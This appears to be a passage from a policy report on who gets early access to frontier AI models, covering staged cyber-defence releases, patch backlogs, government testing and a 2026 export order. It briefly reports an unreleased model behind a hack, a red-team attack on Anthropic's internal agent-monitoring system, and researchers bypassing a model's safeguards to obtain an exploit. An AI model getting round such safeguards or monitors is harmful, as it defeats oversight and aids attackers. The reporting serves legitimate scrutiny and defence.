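Charnock and colleagues propose a fuller list of disclosures: what share of a company's internal computing goes to internal models, how long those models work without human direction, how many changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and roughly how many employees have access and how senior they are. Some of this information would help competitors. News that one company had moved much of its computing power to internal research might also push others to do the same. They propose that companies publish summaries, sometimes after a delay, and give the details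 privately to regulators or trusted outside experts.

Amodei wants the law to go further than reports. He would require every frontier company to give evaluators roughly the access that its employees have, and let the government block internal training and use as well as commercial release. Lifland supports both but expects bitter arguments over individual cases, because nobody can yet measure these risks well. During METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic, its evaluators had restricted access to the company's systems and unreleased models, but they still learned much more than a regulator would from a quarterly summary. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from what they published. It removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying that the aim was to take out "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The evaluators could still publish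 their overall conclusions and state that the redactions existed.

### Should the strongest models stay inside?

The strongest argument for internal-only use is that it limits misuse. If a model can find ways into other people's computers, it is safer to have few users, and a company can log everything its own staff do. Nobody outside can trick the model into helping with an attack or copy its abilities by distillation. The decision is also easy to reverse, because a company can release a model later but can't take back what customers have learned from one it has released. Some of the people Mills spoke to would keep frontier intelligence inside the top companies and let outsiders benefit through products for business, science and mathematics. OpenAI has already published mathematical results from an unreleased model.

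Restricting a model to internal use does little to prevent harm if the model itself is misaligned. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills. An unreleased model was behind the 2026 hack of Hugging Face, an outside company whose platform lets developers share AI models. A misaligned model could do more harm from inside the developer's network, where it has extra permissions, than from a customer's chat window.

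Internal use also removes public scrutiny. When a public model behaves badly, users complain, journalists write about it and the company often fixes it. Staff can find faults too, but they are few and they work for the company. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several vulnerabilities new to the company. A developer that wants to keep its strongest models inside therefore has a reason to let more outsiders examine them.

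METR's staff learned more about Anthropic's models by examining them, but that does not help a hospital, a rival laboratory or a small country that needs advice as good as those models can give. Stix and colleagues worry that undetected progress inside one company could concentrate power enough to disrupt democratic institutions. Their remedies include rules on which employees may use the strongest systems and for what, shared safety information for selected government agencies, and a board to supervise internal use. These measures would make abuse harder, but they would not give outsiders a model as good as the company's.

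Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the nonprofit research group Fast.ai, proposed the reverse arrangement when Fable 5 came out. The laboratory with the best model would agree not to use it for frontier AI work, and everyone else could. Howard argued that the frontier would then stop moving by definition. But another company could use the model to build a better one. That company would then have to stop, and the next could overtake it. The frontier would probably move more slowly, and the companies would be closer together. But the leader would have to keep a promise about its internal work, which is what outsiders find hardest to check.

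A waiting period could partly serve the same purpose. Amodei suggests that the law should bar a company, for perhaps 60 to 90 days, from using a much stronger new model to improve later ones. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. If the company released the model during those months, customers could use it before it had helped to build its successor. For now Anthropic has combined a 14-day wait with a pause on general release, so its researchers will be able to use each new model to improve later ones after two weeks, with no date set for public release.

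## Release in stages, with defenders first

A developer can give outsiders access to a model a few at a time, rather than keeping it inside the company or selling it to everyone. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, a model whose text was unusually fluent for its day. In February it published only the smallest version because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news and spam. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August. It gave a few research partners early access to the largest ones so they could study misuse and ways to detect machine-written text. OpenAI published the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

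Anyone could copy each version of GPT-2 once it was released. In 2022 the researcher Toby Shevlane argued for "structured access" instead, in which the developer keeps the weights. Most people now use frontier models this way. "Differential access" also gives the strongest tools first to the people who must defend against a threat. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, applies that term to Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for cyber defenders.

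### The case for a head start

The argument assumes that an ability will spread whatever one company does. When Glasswing began, *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access to its* (Nolan, 2026) quoted Anthropic as saying that defending the world's computer systems might take years, while AI would advance substantially within months. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other developers would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months and could release them without safeguards. If that is right, withholding the model from everyone would only leave defenders' systems with all their flaws when attackers get something similar.

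Cybersecurity suits this approach because fixes last. Once customers have installed a fix for a flaw, an attacker with a better model gains nothing by finding it. But someone first has to find the flaw, confirm that it is real, write a patch and get people to install it. Suppose the steps after finding a flaw take four months, and attackers will have an equally good model in six. Defenders can then fix the flaws they find in the first two months before attackers can find them. If those steps take eight months, even a flaw found on the first day stays open for two months after attackers can find it, compared with eight months without the head start.

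### How Anthropic ran Project Glasswing

Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 partners on 7 April 2026. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists the launch partners as Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. The others were more than 40 organisations that build or maintain critical software. The listed price was $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, roughly three times what Fable 5.2 costs now, but Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits to cover the partners' use.

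Partners could search their own code for flaws, test finished programs without seeing the source code, secure the devices on their networks and stage mock attacks on their own systems, according to the launch announcement quoted in Willison (2026), *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. Willison, an independent software developer, remarked that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to build buzz. He still thought the restriction was reasonable, partly because respected open-source developers had just begun to say that AI-written bug reports, which until recently were mostly junk, were now often real.

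On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, bringing in industries such as power, water and healthcare. Each organisation first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. Anthropic chose them mainly by how much damage an attack on their code could do, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It also said that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need tools this strong. Its roughly 200 partners were a fraction of 1% of that number.

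The next stage gave more people narrower access. From August, business customers could have Mythos 5 scan their code and suggest fixes but could not ask it questions themselves, according to TNW's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026).

### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI announced a rival programme, Daybreak, on 11 May, with launch partners that included Cloudflare, Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, according to IDM's *OpenAI Daybreak Joins AI Cybersecurity Arms Race*. It has two levels. Daybreak Blue gives verified defenders OpenAI's main models for common defensive work, and Daybreak Red gives approved organisations specialised cyber models for more sensitive tasks. By September, about 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces were using Daybreak, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026).

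In that announcement, OpenAI also committed $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support, which it aimed to have defenders use within six months. The money is meant first for American water and electricity utilities, local governments, community banks and others with small security teams. Glasswing, by contrast, started with some of the richest companies in the world. Their software runs almost everywhere, so one repair at Microsoft protects many people, while a small water utility can mostly protect only itself. But the utility may have nobody to install Microsoft's patches, and access to a model does not solve that by itself. OpenAI is therefore running a pilot that combines access with guided training for water systems and public bodies.

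### Finding flaws outpaced fixing them

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that after a month, the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

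Outsiders can't tell how many of the 10,000 the partners have fixed, because companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can repair their own products without announcing it. Anthropic does publish counts for a separate effort, in which it scans open-source software with its own models and reports flaws to the volunteers and small teams who maintain it. The November figures below are from Anthropic (2026). Coopersmith (2026) preserved the May figures for reports and patches by copying them to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

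| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Patched share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

Between those dates Anthropic reported about 650 flaws a month and maintainers patched about 100. At that pace, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the 4,458 reports that had no known patch in November, even if no more arrived. The true backlog is smaller, because some reports are mistaken or duplicates and Anthropic doesn't learn of every patch, but it seems unlikely to shrink while reports arrive several times faster than patches.

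The security company VulnCheck judged the results more harshly. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 repairs, with just 15 new ones between September and November. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that 217 is the number of entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while 629 includes every patch that maintainers have released, whether or not they answered the report. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, as Cornelißen notes, which may account for some of its tone. The larger number is the better measure of what maintainers have done, but it is still low.

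VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws it credits to Anthropic, and it treats this as evidence that the danger was overstated. But the figure cannot settle the question, because it would also be low if defenders had used their head start to fix the flaws before attackers exploited them.

Progress is limited by how quickly people can check and fix the flaws. Outside security firms check Anthropic's findings by hand, and by November they had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports without that check, in some cases because maintainers had asked for everything, which left the checking to them. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data transfer tool curl, looked at 34 reports and found that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were of low severity, according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing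 Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. By contrast, pancake (2026), who maintains the software analysis program radare2, describes in *Myths in R2Land* receiving 372 well-written reports at one in the morning and finding no false alarms among them. radare2 was a hobby project with one maintainer and a policy of fixing known flaws within 24 hours.

Accurate reports can therefore overwhelm a small project as much as bad ones can. Companies with paid staff do better. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's Claude Security product patched more than 2,100 flaws with an ordinary public model, largely because they were fixing their own code. OpenAI's open-source effort offers finished repairs as well as reports. According to OpenAI's *Daybreak*, the company's work with expert reviewers on 65 projects had produced 661 patches, and maintainers had accepted 458 of them. That is about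 seven per project, compared with roughly one for each of the 680 projects Anthropic has sent reports to. OpenAI took on far fewer projects, though, and may have picked ones whose maintainers had time to respond. In August Anthropic set aside $35 million in credits to help open-source projects patch flaws, but credits only help projects that already have people to use them.

### How big the advantage was, and how long it lasted

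The research group Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Most of them measure how well a model turns a known flaw into a working attack (an exploit). Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

Epoch AI was less sure how much better Mythos Preview was at finding flaws. At 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing also paid for a huge amount of searching, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on them. In curl, which other AI tools had already searched, Mythos Preview initially found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI thinks the model's practical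 advantage in this work was mostly that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at identifying which flaws were serious.

Defenders in Glasswing mainly needed to find flaws, which public models could already do well, so some of the project's benefit probably came from Anthropic's money and the attention the launch attracted. Exploits are more useful to attackers than to defenders, which was a good reason to keep the model from the public. But a working exploit also helps defenders by proving that a flaw is real, so a person doesn't have to check it.

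Rivals took much longer to match Mythos Preview at attacking than at finding flaws. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested it and GPT-5.5, which came out the same month, in a simulated attack on a company network. Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Mythos Preview also completed a second simulation that no model had solved before.

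On 13 June the Chinese company Zhipu AI released GLM-5.2, a free open-weight model. Sivesind (2026), in *Alert*, reported that it was roughly level with Mythos at finding flaws in targeted tests. The release came less than ten weeks after Glasswing began, and three weeks after Anthropic had counted 97 patches in open-source software. On a broader set of narrow hacking tasks, AISI found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. Open-weight models were much further behind at exploiting flaws. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, neither GLM-5.2 nor Kimi K3, a Chinese model from July, completed a full exploit in a set of 41 tasks, while the leading American models completed 20. Defenders therefore had more time than the bug-finding results suggest, though many open-source maintainers could not make much use of it.

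### Who should choose the defenders?

The main objection to Glasswing is that a private company decided which institutions to protect first. heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos* reports that the first users were mainly American companies, agencies and banks, and that AISI was allowed to test the model. European officials spent weeks trying to get access. At one point Anthropic declined to meet members of the European Parliament and representatives of ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. At about the same time, OpenAI offered the European Commission access to its own cyber model, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, so competition gave Europe some alternative.

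Anthropic then agreed to admit ENISA, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on 1 June. A month later the agency still had no access, after a US government export ban, according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026). ENISA began testing about three months after the offer, but without the newest version, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. By then, anyone had been able to run GLM-5.2 for more than two months.

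Anthropic's test of harm also favours large suppliers. A company that runs the hospital records of a country with five million people could never put 100 million at risk, however much that country depended on it. The country's hospitals would still benefit if Microsoft fixed the software that the records system runs on, but that would not help if the flaw was in the records system itself.

The choice also affected business. Shares in seven security companies had fallen by 5% to 11% in March, after news of the model leaked. Two of them, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, became launch partners, while the other five were not on Anthropic's published list. Anthropic, which also sells security products, may have chosen purely on merit, but a company left out had no way to check this or appeal.

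The reply is that somebody had to choose quickly and no public body was ready to, and there is some evidence for this. According to Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*, the European side still had to work out how to hold the access securely when Anthropic made its offer to ENISA. One open question was how far Anthropic could see into EU systems when European bodies used the model. But the export ban caused part of the delay, and ENISA got its offer nearly eight weeks after the launch. A government that isn't ready to use a model can also still say which organisations need it. Many governments already keep lists of critical infrastructure, and Anthropic could have asked for them before April. It did work with the US government before the June expansion, and Washington later took a direct part in choosing partners.

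In cybersecurity, it is fairly clear who the defenders are. Microsoft maintains Windows, and when it fixes a flaw, Windows users everywhere benefit, including those in countries that Anthropic left out. With a superhuman advisor, there would often be no similar defender to give access to first. For instance, a developer that released one in stages during a trade negotiation could help one government against the other, even if it chose its first users carefully.

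## Security agencies as early testers and users

Governments get frontier models early for two purposes, testing and use. Testers try to find out what harm a model could do and report to the developer and other officials, while users apply it to work such as defending a network or sorting intercepted messages. One agency may do both with the same model, but it needs different terms for each. Testing may take only a few weeks and works best on a version with fewer safeguards. Users want the model for years, with enough computing power to run it at scale and a guarantee that the company won't switch it off.

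### Agreements to test models before release

In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, these were the first of their kind. Each company would give the institute access to its major new models before and after public release, and the institute would work with its British counterpart to suggest ways to make them safer. The two institutes also jointly evaluated a model before its release.

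The White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), which President Biden issued that October, made the institute the companies' main contact in government. The institute would lead voluntary, unclassified tests for risks such as cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and AI systems acting autonomously. Other agencies would run classified tests in their own fields, with the Energy Department handling nuclear risks. The institute had 180 days to start testing at least two frontier models before their release (Center for Health Security, 2024). Where appropriate, testers would also look at privacy, discrimination and freedom of expression.

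The Trump administration kept the arrangement but changed its priorities. It renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and renegotiated the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to MeriTalk. On 5 May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers frequently supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed, because testers learn little about a model's capabilities when it refuses a request. Evaluators from across government can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. An official from a security agency may therefore first try a model through the Commerce Department.

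CAISI cannot block a release, but the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026) suggests that its reviews could affect how and when models reach the public. The centre has since changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its remit, set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, covers "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, but does not mention discrimination or freedom of expression.

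The public may now learn less from these tests. In June 2026 Senator Ted Budd wrote to two White House officials about reports that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings. His *CAISI Letter* (Office of Senator Budd, 2026) praises the centre's work on security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and asks the administration to let it publish as much as possible. CAISI has since posted an assessment of GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model, so it has not stopped publishing altogether. But anyone can download and test GLM-5.2, while outsiders can learn what officials found in an unreleased American model only if CAISI publishes it.

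### Executive Order 14409, clause by clause

The order that gave the National Security Agency (NSA) a central role came out of a dispute inside the administration. The NSA intercepts foreign communications and helps protect the government's most sensitive networks. According to LaCasse's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI, cybersecurity*, an earlier draft gave the government 90 days with a new model. President Trump had planned to sign it on 21 May but rejected it after talking to David Sacks, his former AI adviser, who wanted fewer restrictions. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted tighter limits on models such as Mythos. On 2 June, Trump signed a 30-day version, which was close to the voluntary first look his chief of staff and Treasury secretary had favoured.

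Section 3 of the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) contains the rules on frontier models. Clause (a) gives the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities. They must also set the threshold above which a model counts as a covered frontier model. The NSA's director makes the determination after consulting other officials.

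It makes sense to classify the benchmark, because a published one could show attackers which abilities worry officials most, and a developer could train its model to score just under the threshold. But if the benchmark is classified, outsiders cannot check whether the NSA's director treats every company alike. Officials may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", and Budd reads the clause as leaving that choice to the director too, although the wording is ambiguous.

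Clause (b) provides for a voluntary framework with three parts. Under the first two, a developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is covered, and can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners".

Under the order, the government's 30 days come before partners get the model, and partners may then have it for weeks or months before the public does. News coverage often gets this wrong. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026) describes companies sharing models before they release them "to the public", and the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* also refers to review before public release. Anthropic's first Mythos model went to partners about two months before the public could buy a model of the same class. On that schedule,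 a government with the full 30 days would be about three months ahead of the public.

The difference matters more as progress speeds up. Suppose the length of the software tasks that models can complete doubles every 3.7 months, the pace implied by METR's central estimate for Anthropic. A government that always had the newest model one month before the public would have a model that could handle tasks about 1.2 times as long. With a three-month lead, the tasks could be about 1.8 times as long.

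The clause sets a maximum of 30 days but no minimum. It allows "appropriate" requirements on how the government uses a model, but it doesn't limit the 30 days to testing, so an agency could in principle start using a model for its own work. The period counts back from a planned release, so it would never begin for a model like Anthropic's internal Model 2, which the company had no plans to release.

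Under the third part of clause (b), developers can work with the government to select the trusted partners who get early access. The stated purpose is to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure. The order sets no other criteria for choosing partners and provides no appeal for excluded organisations.

Under clause (c), nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. Officials therefore can't cite the section as their authority for a licence, but they could still rely on other laws, as the administration did later in June when it used export controls against Anthropic's newest models. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) overstates the clause by describing it as an explicit prohibition on such requirements.

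The order also requires CISA to help federal agencies, state and local authorities, and operators of critical infrastructure obtain cyber tools. These can include covered frontier models "where appropriate", and the order gives rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as examples of recipients. This could spread the benefits of early access well beyond the security agencies. But the order creates no right enforceable in court, so a hospital that CISA never contacts could not sue for access under it.

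### A framework that few people have read

The agencies had until 1 August to design the voluntary framework. On 3 August the White House said it was finished but would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The next day officials went through it with more than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft. They gave the details only to the companies at the meeting (高, 2026, *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai). Some of those present were still discussing whether they needed another meeting to settle the details.

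The framework would not apply to open-weight models, according to people who spoke to Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) for *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*. Open-weight models were still behind the best American ones, and a Chinese developer would have little reason to join an American testing scheme. But testing before release is more valuable for open-weight models, because developers cannot withdraw them afterward, and GLM-5.2 was already free to download.

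In September more than 25 organisations from left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. They argued in a letter led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology that secrecy helps the largest developers, according to *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* (Stan, 2026). Smaller and open-source companies had mostly been absent from the preview. The complaint is weaker for open-weight developers, since the exemption means the rules would not bind them, but a small company with a closed model would have to plan a release without knowing what officials expect. CBS News (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September.

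Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told 高 that the result is a "soft" compliance system. In Ji's view, companies cannot really refuse once the White House decides a model is a national security risk. Five Democratic senators had complained about changing, improvised instructions and asked for public rules passed by Congress. Trump instead agreed on further voluntary commitments with six companies in September. These concern independent audits and internal controls, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

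At the end of August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference that the agency wanted "access to all the models". He did not say whether any company had yet supplied an unreleased model. Defense One points out that "access" could mean using a model through the company's own service, running a copy in a government environment, or testing its effect on classified networks.

More recent reporting suggests that the NSA now does much more than test models. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the agency scrutinises unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. VandeHei compares this to a "secret regulatory regime". The article names neither the models nor the officials, so outsiders cannot tell whether the NSA ordered companies to hold back,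 persuaded them, or reported problems that they chose to fix. Clause (c) would not have authorised officials to block a release.

### From testing a model to using it

Biden's 2024 memorandum already allowed agencies to move from testing models to using them. Alongside the Commerce Department's safety tests, any agency could test a model before its public release to judge whether it suited the agency's own purposes. Biden also told security agencies to plan their computing facilities with large AI models in mind, and required any use of AI to respect human rights, civil liberties and privacy.

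Trump replaced that memorandum on 5 June 2026, three days after signing Executive Order 14409. The new one, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), tells agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to national security staff "without delay". The instruction is not limited to cyber defence or to models above the order's threshold. Agencies can also deploy customised versions or build their own models where a commercial product would not be secure enough or suit the mission.

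The memorandum gave agencies 120 days to speed up their purchasing, with the aim of "closing the capability gap" between the public and security staff. So in June 2026 the White House thought that much of its own security workforce had less capable AI than ordinary customers. That was plausible, since federal customers got OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models through its approved government service in August, a month after the public release. An agency may test a model early and still wait longer than the public for a version its staff can use every day.

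Computing power is another obstacle. In past years the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies did not budget enough for facilities that can hold the latest chips, and they run their classified AI models mainly on Amazon's cloud, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (DiMolfetta, 2026) quotes the agency's cybersecurity chief, who expects AI to do tasks "much faster" that now take days or weeks.

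Until May 2026 Anthropic's Claude was the only AI tool that the Pentagon allowed in classified settings, according to the Washington Examiner. The Pentagon then signed agreements to use other companies' products on its classified networks. The Examiner lists seven companies (SpaceX, OpenAI, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Google), while the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) counts eight without naming them. Having several suppliers lets the military turn to another company when one objects to a mission.

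### Who decides what the military may do with a model

During contract talks early in 2026, the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic insisted on ruling out some uses, including mass surveillance, according to Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). Hegseth labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a designation that can cut a company off from defence work. Anthropic sued, and a federal judge temporarily blocked parts of the government's action.

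The Pentagon argued that elected leaders and the law should decide what the military does, and that a supplier should not add its own rules. This argument has some force, since Anthropic is not elected. But "lawful" is a loose limit when the law is older than the technology. For example, a statute written when analysts had to read messages one at a time may not forbid an AI system from reading all of them.

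The NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, was using Mythos by April despite the dispute. Defense One reported that by August the agency had its own exceptions with Anthropic and was using versions of the model experimentally. Officials had earlier told The New York Times that the NSA was using Mythos to test the defences of US military networks and was assessing how well the model could find weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. The tests on US networks resemble what defenders in Project Glasswing did with the model, while the work on foreign networks prepares for espionage or attack.

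A compromise appeared in May in a new contract for the spy agencies. It left out the phrase "any lawful use" and included an exception to keep the model away from Americans' data, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Officials said the White House wanted the contract to be a template for other companies.

Two weeks later, NSPM-11 set stricter terms. Agencies must ensure that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system the military depends on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. If a company has repeatedly acted inconsistently with the memorandum's policies, agencies must end its contracts as far as the law allows, though they can grant exceptions of up to a year. The Council on Foreign Relations interprets the termination requirement as covering companies that repeatedly limit the government's use of their technology.

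Under a narrower possible interpretation, the government could accept a contract clause that forbids a use, as it did in May, but still refuse to let a company turn off a model in the middle of an operation. Which interpretation agencies follow matters a lot to the companies, because under CFR's interpretation, a developer that insisted on its own limits in several contracts could lose all of those contracts. The memorandum also provides for a classified annex, as Biden's did, which might settle the question without the public finding out.

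Parts of the NSA temporarily lost access to Mythos 5 in June because of the administration's export control dispute with Anthropic. A contract that stopped the company from switching off its model would not have prevented this, because the interruption came from the government.

### Should security agencies go first?

Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" for intelligence agencies not to have early access to models that could be used for hacking and cyber defence, according to Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026). Attackers might steal such a model or build an equivalent, and the agencies that defend military networks need time to prepare. Himes also wanted the Commerce Department to have a role, which would keep some of the work outside the intelligence agencies.

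The NSA also has an advantage in expertise. VandeHei argues that it is the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test top models by attacking them and to handle a sudden failure of encryption. In 2026, AI companies privately told the government about their rapid progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The NSA was able to judge the danger, and it published guidance in December. It can also compare a new model's abilities with classified knowledge of what foreign hackers can already do, which no company could do alone.

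Government testers may also be the only outsiders able to check a company's claims about an unreleased model. Some Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear that their executives will put profits ahead of safety, and a tester with enough access could show whether that fear is justified. This is a strong argument for government testing, but the tester doesn't have to be a spy agency or keep its results secret.

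Combining the two roles creates a conflict of interest. An agency that breaks into foreign networks benefits when the flaws in those networks stay unpatched. If it also decides which models are covered and helps choose who gets them next, it has a reason to delay access for defenders, particularly foreign ones. There is no public evidence that the NSA has done this, but because the benchmark, threshold and framework are all secret, there might be none even if it had. The roles also overlap in Britain, where the NSA's counterparts have said they have access to Mythos through the AI Security Institute, which tests it.

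Privacy groups worry about how the agencies will use the models at home. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) accuses the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights. NSPM-11 does forbid unlawful surveillance, censorship and ideological bias, and Kosiba has promised that people will always check that the NSA's use of AI complies with the law. But those people work for the agency, and its commanders and directors are responsible for enforcing the rules.

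Courts and legislatures would normally provide the outside check, but neither gets early access. The order defines "agencies" as executive departments and agencies, which excludes Congress and the federal courts, and it gives opposition parties no role. Trump's answer, in NSPM-11, is that accountability runs from voters through the elected president to the commanders. Elections provide some accountability, but the people in charge of these agencies will also be contesting the next election, and their opponents would have only the models on sale to the public.

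A month's head start on a hacking model gives an administration little advantage over a court or a parliament, because better hacking doesn't win legal arguments. A head start on a superhuman advisor would help it more, because government lawyers could use the advisor to prepare their defence of a surveillance programme while the judges and the lawyers challenging the programme worked with something weaker.

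Legislators already depend on the agencies for basic facts about these models. In June Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, recounted the NSA's director saying that Mythos had broken into almost all of the government's classified systems within hours. Defense One (2026) reported that a US official later said Warner had misunderstood, and that the work was part of an exercise to test the security of internal networks. Warner is among the members of Congress best briefed on intelligence, but he had no independent way to check what the model had done.

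## Governments choosing which customers get a model

In June 2026 the US government went beyond testing models and began to influence who could buy them. Over two weeks it issued an order that led Anthropic to take two models off the market, approved a group of organisations to regain access to one of them, and asked OpenAI to limit the launch of its newest models to a few partners. Congress had passed no law for this purpose, and Executive Order 14409, which Trump had signed on 2 June, described companies' cooperation as voluntary.

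### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Three days later, at 5:21 p.m., it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company had to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for noncompliance (News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to act, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

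The order did not bar Americans from using either model, but Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. A developer that already knew each user's nationality could have cut off only foreign users. Developers have adopted identity checks mainly to give trusted users more access, but these checks would also make it easier for a government to exclude people by nationality.

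The government had acted on a report from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing. Amazon's researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to make the model identify several software flaws and write code that exploited one of them. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said that the method could make a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused officials' request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said that the method was narrow and exposed only minor, already known flaws.

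Most of the public evidence supports Anthropic's view of how serious the problem was. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that, in later tests, several weaker models found the same flaws and every model the company tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risk beyond those posed by other public models (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. Lutnick's letter gave no technical details, so outsiders could not check the government's case in the same way.

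### How export law can apply to someone inside the country

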